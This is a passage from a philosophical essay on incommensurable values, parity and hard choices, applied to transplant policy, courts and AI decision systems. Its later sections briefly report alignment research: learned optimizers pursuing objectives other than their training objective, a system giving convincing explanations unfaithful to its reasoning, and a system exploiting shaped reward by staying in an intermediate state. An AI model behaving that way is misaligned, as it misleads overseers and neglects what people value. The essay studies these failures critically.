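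Unlike a promise, a commitment of this sort does not need anyone else to accept it, and the person who made it can withdraw it a moment later. It is also optional. A student may drift into law because it will please her parents, without committing herself to anything about it. Chang considers drifting rational too, since the given reasons do not oppose it.

Chang holds that commitments can create reasons, but only where the given reasons are on a par. This restriction avoids a problem for some followers of Immanuel Kant, who hold that all reasons come from the will and then struggle to explain why nobody can will herself a reason to commit murder. Her argument for this power is that without it people would be slaves to reasons that come from elsewhere. The argument is not decisive, because a person who may take either of two careers already has some freedom, whether or not her choice makes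 one of them better. Chang also accepts that reasons cannot guide a commitment, so at the moment of choice it is hard to distinguish from a sincere coin toss. Unlike a coin toss, though, a commitment changes what the person has reason to do afterwards.

If Chang is right, a wise member of the transplant committee would reject inferior policies, recognise that A and B are on a par, and stop looking for the answer. Wiggins thought that practical wisdom includes discovering what an end such as fairness requires. On Chang's view, the member would have finished discovering what fairness requires and would be deciding how much it will matter. Unlike someone choosing a career, she will not bear most of the consequences herself.

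### Vagueness

Broome thinks that when neither judgment nor formula finds an answer, the comparison is merely vague. Nobody can say whether a reddish-purple patch is redder than a reddish-orange one, but that is because "redder than" is vague, not because there is some fourth relation besides redder, less red and equally red.

The committee could compare policy A, fixed at 1,000 deaths, with versions of B that all leave a 10-point gap but cause different numbers of deaths. B seems clearly better than A at 1,001 deaths and clearly worse at 2,000. For some versions in between, Chang would say that "B is better" and "A is better" are both false, while Broome would say that neither statement is definitely true or definitely false.

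He explains this with a standard theory of vagueness. In this theory, a vague word can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose every exchange rate from 1 to 4 deaths a point is an acceptable way to make "better" precise. Different rates rank A and the original B differently, but at every rate, either one policy is better or the two are equally good. So it is definitely true that one of these relations holds, even though no particular one definitely does.

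Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, first defended the view that incommensurability is vagueness by using the collapsing principle. On this principle, B is better than A if it is false that A is better but not false that B is. Broome imagines an official in Canberra who must name a suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. The official finds it false that Wye is greater, but not false that Exe is. Broome thinks that Exe should obviously get the suburb, and that this could be obvious only if Exe were greater. The principle rules out a zone of definite incomparability with blurred edges, because wherever an edge was blurred, the principle would make one option better. The zone would need perfectly sharp edges, which are hard to believe in.

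Broome has since accepted a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays but does not care how large they are. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. It is therefore false that Ireland is the better destination and not false that France is. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome still thinks the principle holds in ordinary cases, while Elson defends the vagueness view without it. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incomparability and offers a formal model that contains both.

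Broome's more recent argument concerns choices made over time, such as the two-step money pump in which the committee replaces A+ with B and then B with A, ending up with a worse policy than it started with. If the policies are definitely incomparable, each vote was permissible, and it is hard to say what the committee did wrong. If the comparison is vague, the committee definitely made a mistake in at least one vote, though there may be no fact about which. The first vote was acceptable only if a point of the gap is worth at least 2.75 deaths, and the second only if it is worth at most 2.5, and no rate meets both conditions.

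A commitment could also prevent this loss. If the committee had committed itself to regional fairness when it adopted B, B might now be better than A, in which case the committee should keep it. Broome considers this only a partial solution, because people sometimes drift, and because the values they create can also conflict inconclusively with other values. His own view is also incomplete. He denies that the first vote makes the second one wrong, so the committee still needs a separate policy of rejecting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

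Chang objects that treating hard choices as cases of vagueness would make them too easy. If it is unclear whether a vehicle counts as a bus, someone can simply stipulate a sharper definition. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang holds that the relation between the options always permits an arbitrary choice in vague cases but never does in hard cases. A court, for example, should not decide where a child will live by tossing a coin between two definitions of the child's best interests. This does not refute Broome, because vagueness as he describes it does not clearly permit a coin toss. On his account, the two options in a vague case are never both definitely permissible, and an option becomes less permissible as it gets worse.

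### Ignorance, and what is left for wisdom

Someone who still thinks we just don't know the answer must accept that there is an exact number of deaths at which B stops being better than A, even if nobody can ever find it. Broome cannot believe in such undetectable boundaries, for colours or for values. His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that there are no such boundaries, and some philosophers accept them for all vague words.

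The ignorance view is the most encouraging one for defenders of practical wisdom, because it implies that there is a right answer for a trained judge to find. It encourages defenders of formulas just as much, since it implies that there is also a right exchange rate between the goods. But neither side could prove that it had come closer, because no later event would show who was right.

If Broome is right, wisdom includes knowing roughly where the unclear cases begin and keeping a series of decisions consistent. A rule with a range of rates could help with both, although someone wise would have to choose the range. If Chang is right, a judge also has to know when to stop deliberating and take a stand. On either view, she cannot find a winner that the formula has missed in the disputed cases.

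### Courts that must decide

A court must decide a case even when the goods at stake have no common measure. Wright (2025), in *Political Rivalries Among the States, Incommensurability, and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, likens the US Supreme Court's position in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* to that of Antigone and of officials during the COVID-19 pandemic, who also had no common scale for their options. California had banned the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly to turn around. Producers elsewhere argued that the burden on interstate trade outweighed the benefits to Californians.

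The Court rejected their challenge in 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues thought that judges had no way to weigh economic costs to some people against moral benefits to others, and that the choice belonged to voters and their representatives. The other six justices thought courts could make such comparisons. Gorsuch's approach left the choice to people with a stronger claim to make it, but it still produced a winner, because dismissing the case kept the ban in force.

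The British judge Philip Sales and the barrister Frederick Wilmot-Smith likewise regard conflicts between incomparable values as real but manageable, because legislatures and higher courts can settle them. This is a sensible account of who should decide. But a statute that settles how much animal welfare counts does not show that the opposite decision would have been worse, and it may create new conflicts with other laws.

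A court's refusal to weigh two values does not show that they cannot be weighed. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer suggested that people might do well to treat free speech as different in kind from economic efficiency, and to give it absolute priority, even if the two are values of the same kind, because this belief would have better consequences. Waldron (1994), in *Fake Incommensurability*, agrees that the right procedure for an institution may differ from the one a god would use. Judges may therefore have good reason to follow a strict priority even if it is false as a theory of value.

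*Comparison Excluding Commitments*, a paper on adjudication and trade disputes, separates cases in which no suitable measure exists from cases in which a commitment rules out comparison. A ban on selling organs could be an example of the second kind, since a country that regards the ban as part of its identity does not consider what price would justify an exception. This commitment comes before any weighing, whereas the commitments Chang describes are made after weighing has failed.

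A precedent resembles one of Chang's commitments because it changes how later cases should be decided. But it also binds people who had no part in making it and cannot withdraw it the next day, so a court needs authority as well as good judgment.

### Chang's proposal for AI

In the 2025 draft, Chang proposes the Parity Framework, a design for AI systems meant to correct two mistakes about value. One mistake is using a measurable substitute for what people care about. For example, some American health organisations used an algorithm that predicted medical costs to find the sickest patients. Black patients tended to receive less care than others who were equally sick, so their costs understated their illness. The algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified.

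Chang wants machines to work with evaluative information instead, such as a reliable colleague's judgment that a job applicant is productive. This does not remove bias, since a colleague's judgment can be as biased as a cost figure. She also wants separate algorithms for separate kinds of choice, because different values matter in hiring a philosophy professor and a factory manager. This partly addresses the particularist's point about context, though a feature's importance can still vary between two factory jobs.

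The other mistake is to assume that one option must be better or the two equal. Chang would add a fourth output, "hard choice", that sends the decision to people. Suppose a machine classes Arun, who is highly productive, and Bing, who is a creative team player, as on a par. The hiring committee discusses them and commits the firm to productivity. The machine then raises the weight on productivity by the smallest amount that puts Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later applicants. If the committee merely drifts towards Arun, the machine records the decision but continues to treat such cases as hard.

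Chang insists that people must actually make the commitment. Even a machine that could predict it perfectly should not act on the prediction, because the additional reason does not exist until people commit. If the committee only pretended to commit, the machine would start ranking later applicants who are on a par according to the committee's actual values.

According to the draft, the philosopher Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics for representing approximate differences in value, and engineers are building versions of the model. Chang admits that the difficulties are great and that human involvement may make such systems too slow for some uses. The draft also suggests that the mathematics could be useful even if hard cases turn out to be vague or uncertain. That seems right, because a rule that accepts every rate from 1 to 4 deaths a point can flag A and B as a hard case, whatever the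 reason it is hard.

### Whose commitment counts

A hard case, once recognised, must still be resolved, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that an autonomous robot cannot do this as Chang proposes, by creating a reason to choose one option. A robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but it has no will or personal autonomy, which people use to create reasons when they make promises and contracts.

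The robot's designers could try to commit in advance by programming it always to prefer one kind of option. Laitinen and Sahlgren object that the robot would then not recognise the choice as hard, and that new hard cases would appear elsewhere. The transplant policies illustrate the second point. Suppose a machine accepts every rate from 1 to 4, and its designers, who favour fairness, raise the lower limit to just above 2.5. B now beats A at every remaining rate. But A+ and B are equal at 2.75, which is still within the range, so discovering A+ makes the choice hard again.

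Designers may also lack the standing to commit anyone to a choice. Only the chair can run a meeting, and nobody can make the meeting's decisions for it in advance. An engineer who rigs a voting machine has power over the result, but she has not exercised the voters' right to decide. Users have a better claim to that standing, but a fully autonomous robot's choices are not theirs. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user at each hard choice, but it would then be less autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren also consider letting the robot treat both options as good enough and toss a coin. This might be reasonable for choosing between two delivery routes, but not between two foster homes.

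They also worry that parity would make training data enormously complex, because it does not carry over from one pair to the next, and a hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs. The problem may be smaller than they think, since applicants can be scored individually and a range of weights on those scores can generate the pattern of parity.

Their claim that robots have no will is more an assumption than a conclusion, and someone could reject it for a sufficiently advanced machine. Even if such a machine had a will, its commitment would not automatically count as anyone else's. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, Chang compares relying on AI in hard choices to letting well-meaning parents choose one's career and spouse. The parents' choices may be reasonable, but the child gives up part of her agency by always accepting them.

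A hiring committee can commit a firm because the firm has given it that role. If a commitment helps make an answer correct, it matters who makes it and on whose behalf, and skill alone does not settle that. Even if the best-informed and most perceptive transplant committee in the country saw that A and B are on a par, it would still need a further right to commit patients to 50 more deaths a year or to a 30-point gap in access.

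## Whether optimizing an explicit objective rules judgment out

Organizations with the authority to decide often delegate individual decisions to automated systems, such as the score that ranks candidates for donated lungs. Engineers usually build these systems by optimizing something, and some philosophers conclude that a system built this way cannot exercise judgment. But "optimizing" can refer to training a system, to what some systems do when they run, or to a way of describing behaviour, and these senses leave different amounts of room for judgment.

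### Training, searching and describing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what people optimized a system to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. Its example is a bottle cap, which doesn't search for anything itself but keeps water in a bottle because somebody searched through possible designs for one that would.

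Machine learning resembles the search for the bottle cap. To produce a program that recognises animals in photographs, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that the network mislabels fewer pictures. The finished network labels pictures, generally without searching for anything.

Other systems, such as the planning software in Wang's self-driving car, do search for the option that scores best on a stored formula. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems like this. They add that training can also produce a network that searches, and that its objective may differ from the one used to train it.

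An observer can also describe almost any behaviour as maximizing something. A judge's choices, for example, maximize a function built to fit them, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that even bricks have an objective in this sense.

Such descriptions do not exclude judgment, and neither does training. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which, to a first approximation, selected organisms for passing on their genes. Yet it produced people with aims of their own, many of whom decide not to have children. Anyone who has practical wisdom has it in a brain that evolution shaped. The comparison is loose, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) denies that evolution ranks organisms on one scale, because grass and grasshoppers succeed in different ways. But the point does not depend on biology, since a teacher who marks every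 essay out of 100 may still produce pupils who can judge essays.

Searching for the policy with the best score leaves judgment out when the formula fixes the exchange rates between goods in advance. If planning software stores the formula "deaths plus 2.4 times the access gap", its designer has already decided between policies A and B, and nothing about the situation can change that decision. This is a problem with the formula's contents rather than with searching. The software could instead search for the policy that an experienced committee would be most likely to approve after a full discussion. To estimate that likelihood well, it would have to respond to whatever the committee responds to.

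### The Identification Problem

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise a hard choice because designers build them as optimizers. An agent with several objectives usually either combines them into one number, often by a weighted sum (scalarization), or discards dominated options and keeps the rest (Pareto methods).

A scalarized agent cannot treat two options as incomparable. It ranks policies by a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Ranking this way therefore presupposes completeness, as the representation theorems do. The designers of such agents may not believe in the ranking. According to Wang, engineers set the weights in self-driving cars by trying them out in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear which risks.

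Weighted sums have another limitation, which should also bother people who believe in complete rankings. As *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes, they cannot select some policies on the Pareto frontier. Suppose policy M leads to 1,030 deaths and a 20-point gap, which puts it between A and B on both counts. A committee might well adopt it as a compromise. But if each point of the gap counts as k deaths, A scores better than M whenever k is below 3, and B scores better than M whenever k is above 2. At least one of them beats M for any k, so no weighted sum will select it. A different kind of formula can select M. For example, adding deaths to a sixteenth of the square of the gap gives 1,056.25 for both A and B but 1,055 for M, so M wins, since lower is better.

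Pareto methods have the opposite fault: they leave too many options open. A policy with 3,000 deaths and a 29-point gap would remain an option alongside A because its gap is one point smaller, although hardly anyone would hesitate between the two. These methods also do not distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. Wang imagines a shopper comparing three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, whether the shopper considers them equal or incomparable. The difference matters because adding an orange to one bundle should settle the choice if they are equal but may not if they are incomparable.

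Wang calls this inability to recognise incomparable options the Identification Problem. Measuring an agent's uncertainty by how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the available actions does not solve the problem, because an even spread could reflect ignorance or a tie as easily as incomparability.

The problem would remain even if all moral disagreement disappeared. If every expert agreed that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no exact weights for them are correct, designers would still have to give exact weights to an agent that maximizes a single weighted score. Those weights would settle many choices that every expert considered open.

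Wang also thinks people would distrust an agent that never found a choice hard, just as they would suspect something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. This argument is less persuasive. Wang concedes that people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that find nothing hard, but replies that AI agents make a wider range of decisions with less supervision. That difference is a good reason to want an agent to stop at hard choices, but it has little to do with whether people find the agent's character suspicious.

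### A panel of weighting rules

Wang's tentative solution draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare someone facing such a choice to a jury in which each member holds one of the permissible rankings. Wang suggests building this jury into an agent as an ensemble of scalarized models with slightly different weights. The agent would rank one option above another only if every model did, and would otherwise report a hard choice, as machines would in Chang's Parity Framework.

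The liver policies show how this could work. Suppose each policy's score is its deaths plus k times its access gap, with lower scores better, and the models use values of k from 2 to 3. A new policy, C, leads to 980 deaths and leaves an access gap of 30 points.

| Policy | Deaths a year | Gap | Score if k = 2 | Score if k = 2.5 | Score if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 30 points | 1,060 | 1,075 | 1,090 |
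| A+ | 995 | 30 points | 1,055 | 1,070 | 1,085 |
| C | 980 | 30 points | 1,040 | 1,055 | 1,070 |
| B | 1,050 | 10 points | 1,070 | 1,075 | 1,080 |

A and B tie at a rate of 2.5, and A+ and B tie at 2.75. Both rates lie within the range, so the models differ on how to rank each pair and the agent reports a hard choice. C beats B at any rate below 3.5, which covers the whole range, so all the models rank C above B and the agent prefers C.

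The choice between B and a policy with a 30-point gap is hard when that policy leads to more than 990 but fewer than 1,010 deaths. This zone is 20 deaths wide because the two gaps differ by 20 points and the highest and lowest rates differ by one death per point. If the rates ran from 1 to 4, the zone would run from 970 to 1,030, and the choice between C and B would be hard too. So which choices the agent finds hard depends on the range of rates somebody gave it.

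Engineers use a related technique, robust optimization, to make decisions when they are unsure of the weights. Wang stresses that robust optimization assumes correct weights exist but are unknown, while the ensemble assumes there are none. But the comparison of A with B has the same result under either assumption.

There is little reason to call the ensemble practically wise. The difference between two policies' scores changes at a constant rate as k changes, so a clerk with a printed card could apply the ensemble by checking only k = 2 and k = 3. The ensemble also gives a point of the gap the same weight in the capital as in the mountains, so the particularist's objection to a single rate applies to it too. Because two policies with different gaps can tie at only one value of k, the ensemble never ranks them as equally good. Someone who thinks A and B are exactly equal would consider that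 a mistake.

The ensemble is a looser formula that reproduces one part of a wise person's skill, recognising when the considerations on her list do not decide the case. Wang's diagnosis is too broad, because each model in the ensemble is an optimizer, yet the agent as a whole can report that neither option is better. Earlier agents could not do this because they relied on a single ranking.

Choosing the range still takes judgment. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute over one such number, the confidence threshold in Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union tested the service by comparing photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. The service produced false matches, a disproportionate 40% of them for people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the threshold lower than it recommended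 for such a sensitive use. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that purely quantitative thresholds cannot settle hard choices in a system's design, and that the people affected by a system need ways to object while it is being designed, trained and used.

### The Resolution Problem

An agent that has flagged the choice between A+ and B still has no preference between them. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. If Sartre's student thought it over and decided to fight, he would have changed what mattered to him, whereas tossing a coin would give him an answer but no preference. Wang takes it as a fact that no known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives as people do. Some systems can modify their reward functions, but only within frameworks that people designed for their own purposes.

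A self-driving car in traffic has no time to refer a choice to a person. Wang considers it acceptable to choose randomly between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but often not for more important choices. When neither method is suitable, there is some reason to want an agent that can resolve hard choices itself. But such an agent might adopt objectives that people would reject, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. Wang reaches no overall verdict.

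*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) suggests that an agent can resolve some conflicts without fixing any weights. In its example, someone who cares about both compassion and honesty, but does not know how much of one to give up for the other, can divide a broad option into more specific versions and work out how each does on both values. One version may be better on both than the alternative. The woman who sincerely praises a side dish has found such a version. The transplant committee might likewise find a variant of A that still leads to 1,000 deaths but leaves only a 9-point gap, which would beat B outright. An optimizer can have this valuable skill too. But it removes a conflict only if such a version exists, and the committee may look hard and find none.

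### Postponed weights and frozen objectives

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that keeping several objectives separate helps much, because it only postpones the choice of how to weight them. A system can list the policies on a Pareto frontier without ranking them, but to act it has to adopt one. It must then rely on a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and nobody could answer such questions for every decision. Spizzirri thinks written principles have the same defect, since an instruction to be helpful and harmless states a conflict between two goods without resolving it.

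Spizzirri is right that a system has to choose in order to act, but a wise committee member also has to vote for A+ or B, and Spizzirri admits that the alternative kind of system he favours would have to choose too. Drawing lots does not conceal a weighting. Spizzirri regards such arbitrary picking as giving up on aligning a system with human values. That seems too harsh where those values favour neither option, although drawing lots may still be inappropriate when lives are at stake.

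Spizzirri's more original claim is that the fault lies in freezing a specification, which he calls closure. All institutions and moral outlooks specify something, but in his view a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to the activity it governs. He distinguishes four kinds of closure. The numbers inside a network may stop changing after training, the objective may stay fixed, human oversight may lapse, and the concepts through which the system interprets its values may be impossible to revise. He counts a system as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if it keeps learning in other ways.

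In one of his examples, trainers teach a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the original training does not determine which, because nobody had needed the distinction.

The score for ranking liver patients could become outdated in a similar way. It subtracts points for distance partly because long journeys damage organs. If hospitals had a machine that kept livers healthy for days, distance would matter much less, but a score with a fixed λ would still rank nearby patients ahead of sicker ones farther away.

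Spizzirri thinks that updating the score by retraining a system on a schedule only provides "a fresher dead snapshot", because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. He wants systems whose values and concepts develop continuously through dealings with people. This demand seems stronger than his examples support. An authority that revises λ whenever cases show that it is wrong exercises judgment each time, even though the score stays fixed between revisions. Spizzirri also acknowledges that continuous development is dangerous, because a system's values could drift away from people's, someone could manipulate them, and the procedure for monitoring them could itself become fixed. His argument is convincing against an exchange rate that nobody may revise, but less so against exchange rates in general.

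### Goods left out of the objective

An influential mathematical result helps explain why researchers distrust fixed objectives. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several goods and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one good eventually means less of another. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles into a final state, every good missing from its objective ends up at its minimum.

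If a good missing from the robot's objective were still above its minimum in the final state, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes. That would raise the robot's score, so that state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the overall value is the sum of the four amounts. The squares of the amounts cannot add up to more than 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximizes only revenue plus engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, it will push those two up to about 7.1 each and the others down to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the researchers' own calculation, the overall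 value rises at first, which would encourage the designer, and then falls.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, it applies when the missing good can fall far enough and the available amounts of other goods cannot compensate for an unlimited loss of it. Later work found that a small error may be enough. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), designers give a system a little reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. The best strategy under that reward is to stay in that state indefinitely.

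The result extends Heinzerling's point that a formula may give an unmeasured good a weight of zero. The more policies a system can consider, the more likely it is to find one that sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. Officials who choose among A, A+ and B only to minimize deaths will merely ignore the access gap, and they get A+ with a gap of 30 points. But a system with the same objective that is free to redesign the whole transplant network might save two more lives by closing every centre in the poorest region.

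The model assumes that the person has a complete ranking that she cannot fully write down, so it does not show that goods lack a common measure. The danger also arises when people pursue the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points to economic research on the same problem in contracts, where people who work towards a measurable target may neglect what their employer wanted. A wise official, however, can notice a neglected good once it begins to suffer, even if nobody had listed it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, in their model, a person can benefit from the robot by changing its objective at regular intervals. That counts against Spizzirri's view that periodic updating merely replaces one frozen target with another.

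### Practices instead of goals

*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay by Peli Grietzer in The Gradient, argues that rational people act by taking part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards of excellence, rather than by pursuing final goals. A mathematician who wants mathematics to flourish promotes it by doing good mathematics, not by spreading true theorems through bribery or fraud. The essay's slogan for this is "promote x x-ingly", so someone who cares about kindness promotes it kindly. The idea resembles Wiggins's point that visiting a sick friend is part of being a good friend, not a means to it.

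In Grietzer's sketch, an agent scores an act for how kind it is, adds a score for how much kindness the act will lead to in the agent's later conduct, and caps both scores, with a lower cap on the second. Suppose the caps are 10 and 4. A cruel act scores 0 for its own kindness and at most 4 for its effects, however much kindness it leads to later. A kind act might score 8 for its own kindness and 1 for its effects, for a total of 9. A slightly less kind act with large benefits might score 7 and 4, for a total of 11. The agent would choose the act with large benefits, but it would never choose the cruel act when either of the others was available.

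This procedure is itself an explicit objective, and Grietzer concedes in a note that such deliberation can still count as maximizing expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. The essay argues against an agent that evaluates outcomes separately from the acts that bring them about, so it does not show that an objective function excludes judgment. The sketch uses judgment to score how kind an act is. Grietzer suggests that a language model could supply initial scores during training and that human experts could check whether later versions improve on them.

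The proposal protects neglected goods more than it helps settle conflicts. An agent that promotes health fairly would be less likely to close the transplant centres in the poorest region. But a committee could adopt either A+ or B fairly and kindly, so it would still need to know which to choose. McDowell would look for an answer in how the virtues fit together, a question Grietzer sets aside.

### Networks that learn from cases

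Somebody could write down all these objectives, but a trained network may contain no written rule for weighing goods. Dancy suggested that networks might help to explain how people learn morality without principles. Marcello Guarini explored the idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained a small neural network on descriptions of moral cases, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable, to see whether it could classify cases without any explicit moral principle. Guarini concluded that some worthwhile classification is possible this way, but he thought that the best explanation of how people reclassify cases, when they change their minds about earlier verdicts, involves principles.

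A network can also be holistic in Dancy's sense, because its response to one feature can depend on all the others. Yet a trained network is a finite set of numbers and operations. If one judged as well as a wise person in every case, it would help particularists by showing that good judgment does not require a rule anyone can state. But it should also concern them, because it would be evidence against the stronger claim that no finite procedure could match such a person.

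Writing before Wang, Goodman (2021) observes in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning always needs an objective function that reduces success to a single number. If Chang is right about parity, no such number can represent how options on a par compare. Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and that people should not ask it to.

This argument conflates the score a system receives in training with a score for the options it compares. Suppose trainers show a network thousands of pairs of policies, each labelled "first is better", "second is better", "equal" or "hard". They can train it to minimise a single number, the proportion of labels it gets wrong. That number measures the network's accuracy and does not place any policy on a scale. A network that labelled every pair correctly would recognise hard choices, but that would not settle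 how to make them.

Goodman's main illustration is fairness in hiring software. One definition requires that qualified men and women have the same chance of being recommended, and another requires this for all men and women, qualified or not. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that several attractive conditions like these generally cannot all be met at once. Goodman infers that some definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one. But the proof does not establish parity. Even if designers cannot satisfy every condition, one definition might still be better than another, at least for a particular job, just as A+ is better than some policies that it does not dominate.

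Training on a single number can still limit what a network learns, mainly because of the data. Developers commonly align language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, training a second model to predict those preferences as a score, and then training the language model to score well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people generally have to state a preference and cannot reply that the answers are incomparable. Wang makes a similar complaint. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it only after much thought, but the record of the choice is the same in each case.

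Developers could add a fourth label, as in the example of the policies. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, since most people have never had to distinguish incomparable options from equal ones, and a small group of experts who could do so would not represent everyone else. The first difficulty seems manageable, because developers could ask people whether a slight improvement to one option would change their answer, instead of asking them to use the philosophical term.

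A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a list of preferences can record that one group puts free speech above the moderation of harmful content and another does the reverse, but not the arguments either group would give. Suppose two committee members both prefer B to A, one because the gap results from favouritism and the other because she wants every region to have similar access. They will vote differently when a gap has an innocent cause. A network trained only on their earlier votes has no basis for deciding which of them to follow.

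A network trained to maximize a score does not necessarily adopt that score as its goal. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that the agent need not value the reward itself. That leaves open what the network does pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to whatever is red, since either habit would have earned full marks in training. Similarly, a network that reproduced all of a wise committee's past decisions could have learned what the committee cared about, or something else that happened to accompany it in those cases. Only new kinds of cases would show which it had learned.

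## Whether AI systems show practical judgment

Several philosophers expect AI systems to go wrong in new kinds of cases, and conclude that they cannot have practical wisdom. Researchers have since tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on many thousands of conflicts between values. The models often respond sensibly when the stakes change, but their answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question.

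### Arguments that machines cannot be wise

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) draws on McDowell, Wiggins and Nussbaum to argue that machines are unlikely to acquire full moral sensitivity, the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how. One example is a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine. If he refuses, the robot must decide whether to tell his family. The right answer depends on, among other things, how clearly he can think and whether his relatives are concerned or overbearing. A programmer could write a rule that mentions "appropriate concern", but the robot would then need more rules to recognise it in a tone of voice or a pattern of visits. Graff thinks no finite set of rules would be enough.

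A robot that learns from examples avoids this problem but may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it has learned to step in when a patient who must avoid gluten tries to buy bread. A person would understand that the point is to prevent harm. The robot may only have learned to react to things that look like bread, so when gluten-free bread reaches the shops, it stops him from buying that too. Image-recognition networks make stranger mistakes. One labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers had altered it so slightly that people see no meaningful difference.

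McDowell thinks people continue a pattern correctly because they share a sense of which things are similar. Graff adds that this shared sense depends on a common biology and upbringing. A child who has hurt someone hears "How would you feel?" and understands what was wrong, whereas a network in training usually receives only a label or a number. Graff worries that a network's good record gives little assurance about new cases, but does not claim that a network could never choose well. With people, we also look for signs of understanding, such as the reasons they give and how they respond to correction, and Graff thinks networks cannot show these signs.

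A language model can give reasons for a verdict, describe how a patient would feel, and revise the verdict when someone points out what it missed. But it learned to produce such replies from human writing, so they may not be evidence of the understanding they indicate in a person.

Groff and Symons reach a stronger conclusion in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* For Aristotle, full virtue combines practical wisdom with good character, which includes having the right feelings. Groff and Symons think a machine would have no feelings, but they grant for the sake of argument that it could behave as if it had good character. It would then resemble a nice teenager, who wants to do the right thing and manages in routine situations but cannot always tell what to do when values conflict. For example, a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day might get the chance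 to hear a favourite band in another town, which he has wanted to do all his life. A mature adult might think it forgivable to break the promise, while a teenager might insist that a promise is a promise.

They argue that training cannot supply what the teenager lacks. A machine that learns respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another still needs a way to decide which takes priority. A third set of examples could teach it that, but it would then need a way to decide when to follow the third set.

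This regress is less of a problem for a network that learns from whole cases, which contain both values and show how somebody resolved the conflict. The regress would also be a problem for people, who learn to balance respect and fairness during a finite upbringing. Groff and Symons reply that wise people have a power which, by definition, does not reduce to rules or regular patterns. But if this is true by definition, no behaviour could show that a machine had the power, and the definition gives no reason to expect a machine without it to make any particular mistake.

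Semler (2025) gives a different reason for caution in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*. Semler argues that artificial agents' lack of consciousness and feeling affects relationships and responsibility in ways that justify reserving certain decisions for humans. The argument is mainly about who should decide, and it could hold even if a machine's decisions were excellent.

Supporters of machine ethics answer that a system does not need feelings or an upbringing if it reliably distinguishes between cases that call for different treatment. That seems the right standard for deciding whether to rely on its verdicts. It also resembles McDowell's account of virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, although he adds that a kind person acts because she is aware of the requirement.

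Even Graff thinks machines may meet this standard in limited areas of public life where people want impersonal decisions. Many countries already use checklists or decision trees to ration treatment after disasters. Other public decisions need more discretion. Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because officials relied on checklists and algorithms instead of examining individual cases. Ranking patients for a donated liver looks more like disaster rationing, although someone still has to choose λ.

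### Implied exchange rates

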